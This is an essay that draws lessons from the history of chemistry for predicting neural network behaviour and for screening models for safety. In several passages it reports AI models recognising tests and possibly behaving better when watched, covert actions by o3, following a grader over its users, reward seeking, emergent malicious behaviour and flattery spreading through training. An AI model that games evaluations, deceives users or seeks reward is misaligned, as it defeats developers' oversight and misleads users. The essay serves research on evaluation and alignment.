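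Safe behaviour is especially hard to screen for, because developers can observe only a sample of a model's behaviour before it is put into real use. Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 60 behave well everywhere, 35 behave badly in the test, and 5 behave well in the test but badly in use. Screening would remove the 35 and cut the share of bad models from 40% to about 8%. Repeating the test would not remove the other 5, because they would pass every time. At BASF, by contrast, a second test could expose a useless catalyst that had passed by accident, because the errors were mostly independent.

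Such a difference between test and use is plausible because models can often recognise tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This doesn't show that a model will behave differently when tested, but another experiment that year gives some reason to worry that it might. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this belief explained part of the improvement.

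Developers can improve the screening by keeping some tests out of the selection process, as Chen and colleagues did with their larger tasks. A withheld test can catch a model that has adapted to particular questions, but not one that recognises tests in general. Developers can also observe models in ordinary use or examine their activations, a method that revealed awareness of testing that Claude Opus 4.6 had not stated. These checks are most informative when developers don't use them for selection. If a developer keeps retraining a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the monitor has become another screening test, and the absence of alarms is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

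## Whether neural networks meet the conditions that made chemistry predictable

Chemists' predictions depended on conditions they could mostly take for granted. Here are five of them, with what each would mean for neural networks.

| Condition | How chemistry met it | What it would mean for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units are the same in every sample | Any sample of pure tin will do | A feature found in one network turns up in others, whichever tool someone uses |
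| A measurable quantity puts the units in order | Atomic weight, then atomic number | Some number shows where a feature or skill is missing |
| Other properties change smoothly along that order | Density does, melting point doesn't | Known values on either side of a gap give the value in the gap |
| People can check a prediction by independent means | Vapour density settled beryllium's valence | A second method or team gets the same answer |
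| Failures are cheap | BASF's first large reactors burst in a concrete chamber | Developers find their mistakes before a model does harm |

No method needed all five conditions. The search for the ammonia catalyst worked without an ordering variable, and counting the isomers of butane required little more than that all carbon atoms behave alike. Some of the methods could therefore still work on neural networks even if networks fail one of the conditions.

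### Are the units the same everywhere?

Silicon atoms behave the same way wherever they come from, but a neural network's features depend on its data and architecture, and on the tool that extracted them. Even retraining a feature dictionary on the same activations can change most of its entries.

Joshi and colleagues explain that tools can disagree because whether two things can be told apart depends on the test used. If every change of sentiment in a set of texts comes with a change of topic, for example, those texts can't be used to separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature. Chemists had this problem with didymium, which they listed as an element for over forty years until Carl Auer von Welsbach separated it into two elements in 1885. But chemists eventually reached elements that no chemical method could divide, whereas larger dictionaries keep dividing features.

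Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) point out in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that training may also move features, so that a network stores the same concept in a different direction after an update. They avoided this in their experiment by measuring features at one layer and training only the layers above it, but developers often train every layer.

Larger patterns may be more constant than individual features. Simon and colleagues cite work on diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Models with quite different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. The overall relation between input and output recurs across these models, but a researcher can't use it to predict what is inside them.

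A finished network fully meets the condition because every copy has the same weights. Researchers can change one part of a copy and run both versions on the same million inputs. Chemists in 1870 could not do a comparable experiment on an atom. An inventory of a network's parts may therefore support good inferences about that network. But developers replace their models every few months, and people most want to make inferences about the next model.

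### Is there an order, and is it smooth?

Simon and colleagues warn that most network statistics don't follow a simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Likewise, the densities of the elements show no pattern when the elements are listed alphabetically.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found one clear regularity. It concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When they trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, sharpness rose and then levelled off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A short calculation shows where this number comes from. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is about ½λw², where λ is the curvature and w is the distance from the minimum. The slope is λw, so one training step changes w to

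w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

If the learning rate η is 0.01 and the sharpness λ is 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w shrinks. If λ is 210, each step multiplies w by −1.1 and overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, or 200. Theorists have since explained how overshooting pushes the network back towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain why sharpness rises, at least in realistic networks.

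This law describes how training proceeds, but it gives little idea of what the network will learn. The evidence on whether what it learns develops smoothly is mixed. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven training algorithms. The dominant component of the weight changes accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This component grew along a nearly straight line, so the researchers could extrapolate it from early in training. The extrapolation made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the performance.

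*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory predicting that an agent will move from simple strategies that fall far short of the best possible reward to complex ones that come close. In a small grid world, the shortfall dropped in sudden steps, and a measure of complexity jumped at the same time.

The two results are compatible because the first concerns overall reasoning performance in large models that had already learned a great deal, and such averages can hide sudden gains in single skills. Average performance may change steadily enough to interpolate, as atomic weight does, while a particular behaviour may change less regularly, as melting point does.

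### Checks and cheap failures

Networks best meet the last two conditions. Researchers can train many agents with different histories, whereas chemists could not vary the history of an element such as silicon. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks and observed what they pursued in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They did this because nobody has a principled way to predict an agent's goals from its training history.

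Outsiders can also repeat some experiments cheaply. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same experiment during a training course and did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that a pattern found in one network can't be assumed to hold in another.

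Failures do little harm only when someone notices them. BASF's engineers could easily tell when a steel tube had burst, but a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use gives no obvious sign of failure until people are relying on it.

### When a classification supports inference

In 1843 John Stuart Mill pointed out that chemists keep finding new properties that all samples of phosphorus share, while white things have nothing in common except being white. This makes phosphorus a natural kind, unlike the class of white things. The philosopher Richard Boyd later proposed that a class supports inference when some mechanism keeps its properties together. People can rely on such a class without knowing the mechanism, as long as the mechanism keeps working.

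Some traits of language models seem to come in groups. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and reported signs that the benefits can also spread more widely.

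These results suggest that "misaligned model" is a category more like phosphorus, whose samples share many properties, than like white things, which may share only their color. If a model deceives its users about code, it's reasonable to suspect it of misbehaving in other areas. But nobody is sure why these traits occur together. One plausible explanation is that they occur together in the human writing that models learn from. In that case, they might not occur together in a model that learned mostly from its own trial and error, and a developer who knew only that they had done so before would have no warning.

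Classifications can also help people find the mechanism. *Classification and the periodic table* (2012) describes Mendeleev's table as an empirical arrangement that gave later scientists something to explain. But it calls this a mixed case because much of atomic theory came from other work, especially the study of radioactivity.

### Periodic tables of other things

Mendeleev's success led people to draw up periodic tables of isotopes, molecules, fungi and flowers. Most of these tables predicted little, usually because the ordering variable had too little to do with the properties people cared about.

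The Soviet chemist F. M. Shemyakin arranged molecules by the sum of their atoms' atomic numbers. Carbon monoxide (6 + 8) and nitrogen (7 + 7) both total 14 and have similar boiling points. But ethane and fluorine both total 18, and ethane is a fuel while fluorine is a gas that reacts with almost everything. In biology, someone could arrange imaginary mammals in a table by tail and ear length, and it would have plenty of gaps, but there would be no reason to expect an animal to fill any of them. I. Yu. Popov, who used this example, reviewed the serious attempts to build such tables in biology and came to a pessimistic conclusion.

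Even reports of successful predictions should be read with care. In the 1890s Nikolai Morozov, a revolutionary held in a Russian fortress, made a table of hydrocarbon groups and noticed that it closely resembled Mendeleev's table of elements. He inferred that Mendeleev's table was missing a column of elements with no valence, which is what the noble gases turned out to be. But his book came out in 1907, when chemists already knew about the noble gases, so readers had to trust his account of when he had the idea.

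In the 1980s Alois Haas noticed that certain small groups of atoms containing fluorine, such as CF₃, behave much like single atoms of chlorine or bromine. He arranged these groups in their own periodic table, predicted some of their properties and made new compounds. Each kind of group always contains the same few atoms, so these groups meet the first condition nearly as well as elements do.

The best example of prediction before mechanism comes from physics. By 1962 physicists knew three groups of short-lived particles with masses of about 1,232, 1,385 and 1,533 MeV, roughly 150 apart. Murray Gell-Mann's classification had a place for one more particle, and he used this spacing to predict a mass of around 1,680 MeV. Physicists found the particle in 1964, with a mass of 1,672 MeV. Gell-Mann made the prediction before he proposed that such particles consist of quarks. It was riskier than interpolation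 because all the known masses in the series were lower than the predicted one.

Gell-Mann's table of particles came from a mathematical symmetry that fixed the number of positions in it. The closest equivalent for neural networks is the list of features for group operations, where mathematics also determines the positions. An inventory of features from a language model has no such structure so far. Predicting from one is closer to the method of the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, who expected a variation found in one cereal to appear in its relatives. This method can work well, but only for traits that someone has already seen somewhere.

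### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, machine learning researchers argued publicly about working without theory. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a ten-year-old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, a collection of tricks that work well for reasons nobody understands. In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by alchemy they meant a method that produces practical results, and that they did not intend the word as an insult.

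Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared restricting research to methods with a good theory to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight. He also blamed that attitude for leading most researchers to abandon neural networks for years, despite good evidence that they worked.

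The iron catalyst supports LeCun's account of history, since it was used for over sixty years before chemists understood it. But in *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi replied that a lack of theory wasn't the problem. He said newcomers couldn't learn why methods worked because researchers didn't explain them in terms of small, well-understood parts. He wanted simple experiments and theorems. According to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues suggested more specifically in 2018 that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and run basic sanity checks on its results.

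Mittasch worked in much this way when he added possible impurities to iron one at a time, so the two positions are closer than they first appeared. Rahimi's complaint has also held up, since better checks would have caught the comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW.

The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) is by a cryptography teacher who often compares the field before Claude Shannon's work and the invention of public-key methods to alchemy. A code can work for years and then fail completely under a clever attack. Chemical elements don't change their behaviour to get round tests, but people attack AI systems, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. A long record of success is therefore weaker evidence for codes and AI systems than it is in chemistry.

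The Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* panel, which included LeCun, later discussed whether the field was alchemy or science. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still judged that training and using large models is more alchemy than science.

### Theory first or description first

Simon and colleagues nevertheless think a theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They expect it to describe averages and other broad quantities rather than every weight, as the physics of gases describes pressure rather than every molecule. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability, the study of what networks have learned, to biology. Interpretability researchers would find phenomena for the theory to explain, as they did when they found that networks use waves to do modular addition.

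They answer the objection that people have tried for decades without success by arguing that the most interesting phenomena appeared only recently, in large models, and that researchers can now test ideas quickly. In response to the objection that theorists understand only toy networks, they say partial theories, such as rules for transferring learning rates between models, are already useful. They list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, including how to calculate scaling exponents in advance.

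Their most important concession is that they think a mathematical theory of training will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Their reason is that it is very hard to write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it. The theory could succeed on all ten problems and still not predict whether a model will deceive its users.

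Other researchers put description first. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to biology after the invention of the microscope, when people had to look at cells for a long time before they could explain much. They suggested that if the same features recur across networks, researchers might one day draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features. If features don't recur, they wrote, researchers may have to concentrate on a few important models. Evidence since then points to partial recurrence, with stronger support in vision models than in language models.

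The history of chemistry partly supports both sides. Bohr would have had much less to explain without the periodic table, which supports Olah. But chemists would not have discovered the nucleus by describing more compounds, and the table's columns made sense only after physicists had studied radiation and spectra. Description is most useful to theorists when it is quantitative, like the oxygen counts that rise by exactly one from silver to antimony. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability is still mostly qualitative.

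### A theory of which traits spread

Some researchers are trying to build a theory directly about behaviour. They borrow from population genetics, treating a model's possible answers as a population and training as selection. A trait can be anything measurable about an answer, such as whether it flatters the user. Soubki and colleagues show that the average level of a trait, T, changes in one update by

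ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the answer's probability changes. The second term covers changes in the trait score itself, as when a feature's direction rotates, and is zero for any trait judged from the text alone. Biologists know this formula as the Price equation.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, so the share of flattering answers rises to 48%. Flattery can rise this way even if it isn't rewarded directly, as long as the answers earning more reward also flatter more often, an effect Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

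The demonstration used a small model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about which answer another person had suggested, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers. When at least half of the hints in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the final tests. The Price equation tracked this change closely.

The equation is true by definition, and calculating ω requires the updated model, so that agreement doesn't show that researchers can forecast a change. The experiment does show that they can account for a change accurately from samples, and it identifies how the change came about.

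*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to one. Its starting point is the model after it has learned from example conversations and before reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the answers and has an average advantage Ā, meaning that it earns that much more reward than other answers to the same prompt on a standard scale, each batch of training raises its log-weight by

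Δθ = c × π × Ā,

where c is a constant for the training recipe. The researchers fitted the constant to one run and reused it for others, then compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs. They report that using both prevalence and advantage predicts how behaviours change more accurately than prevalence alone.

This meets several of the conditions that made chemistry predictable. Both inputs can be measured before the training run, and the change depends smoothly on them. The formula also implies that, if the advantage stays constant, a behaviour takes about ten times as long to go from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers as from 1% to 2%. A rare behaviour could therefore stay almost invisible for most of a training run and then spread quickly, without any change in what causes it.

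*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model that can work out what its grader rewards can use this skill on any task.

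An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking competes with skills specific to each task. Learning to seek reward in one environment helps in the others, so the effects add up as the number of environments grows. In the model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can prevail over the task-specific skills if training is varied enough. This requires that reward-seeking is more effective on average from the start and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic and recommends testing them one at a time in small models.

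These predictions could turn out false, which is a strength. Defending them against the Olmo result by claiming that Olmo's training wasn't varied enough would be accommodation. In a fair test, researchers would measure the variety of several training runs and write down which models should seek reward before testing them.

All of these methods are limited because a researcher must name a trait before measuring how common it is or how much reward it earns. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if no answer showed it, however much reward it would have earned. In a real model, a behaviour that appears once in a million answers will probably not appear in a sample of a few thousand.

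### Whether empirical rules are safe enough

Rahimi argued in 2017 that alchemy may be acceptable for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important for it. That concern has since grown. Classification is least reliable for cases that don't fit the pattern, as the lanthanides didn't for Mendeleev, and dangerous new behaviour would probably be such a case. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* gives this as a reason to make tests of current models a lower priority, since they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

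Against this, chemists made many hazardous processes reliable with empirical rules. In 1891 Henry Le Chatelier published one for estimating how much of a mixed gas can be in air before the air becomes flammable:

L = 1 / (x₁/L₁ + x₂/L₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of the two gases in the mixture, and L₁ and L₂ are their separate limits. Methane's limit is about 5% and propane's about 2.1%, so the limit for an equal mixture is about 3.0%. A simple average would give 3.6%, which is dangerously high. Chemists didn't have a proper theory of how flames spread through chain reactions until the late 1920s, and engineers still use the rule.

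Past trials can be a poor guide when the material changes, as an explosion at BASF's ammonia works in Oppau showed. Workers there used small explosive charges to loosen hardened heaps of fertiliser. Tests had suggested that the mixture could not explode, and workers had reportedly fired about 20,000 charges without an accident. On 21 September 1921, some 4,500 tonnes blew up and killed more than 500 people. A new drying process had left the fertiliser drier and less dense, and its composition was probably uneven.

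If the conditions had stayed the same, 20,000 safe blasts would have been excellent evidence of safety. With no accidents in n independent trials, the risk per trial is very likely below 3/n, which is 0.015% here. Nobody knew that moisture and density mattered, so nobody realised that the old trials were no longer evidence that blasting was safe.

Engineers who use Le Chatelier's rule know which gases it works for and that they have to correct for temperature. AI developers don't know the limits of their predictions as well for most model behaviour. They often change a model's size, data and rewards together, and they can't say which of those changes makes their earlier tests irrelevant. A theory could help a great deal by identifying those changes, even if it predicted no new behaviour. The theory behind μP already helps in this way with learning rates.
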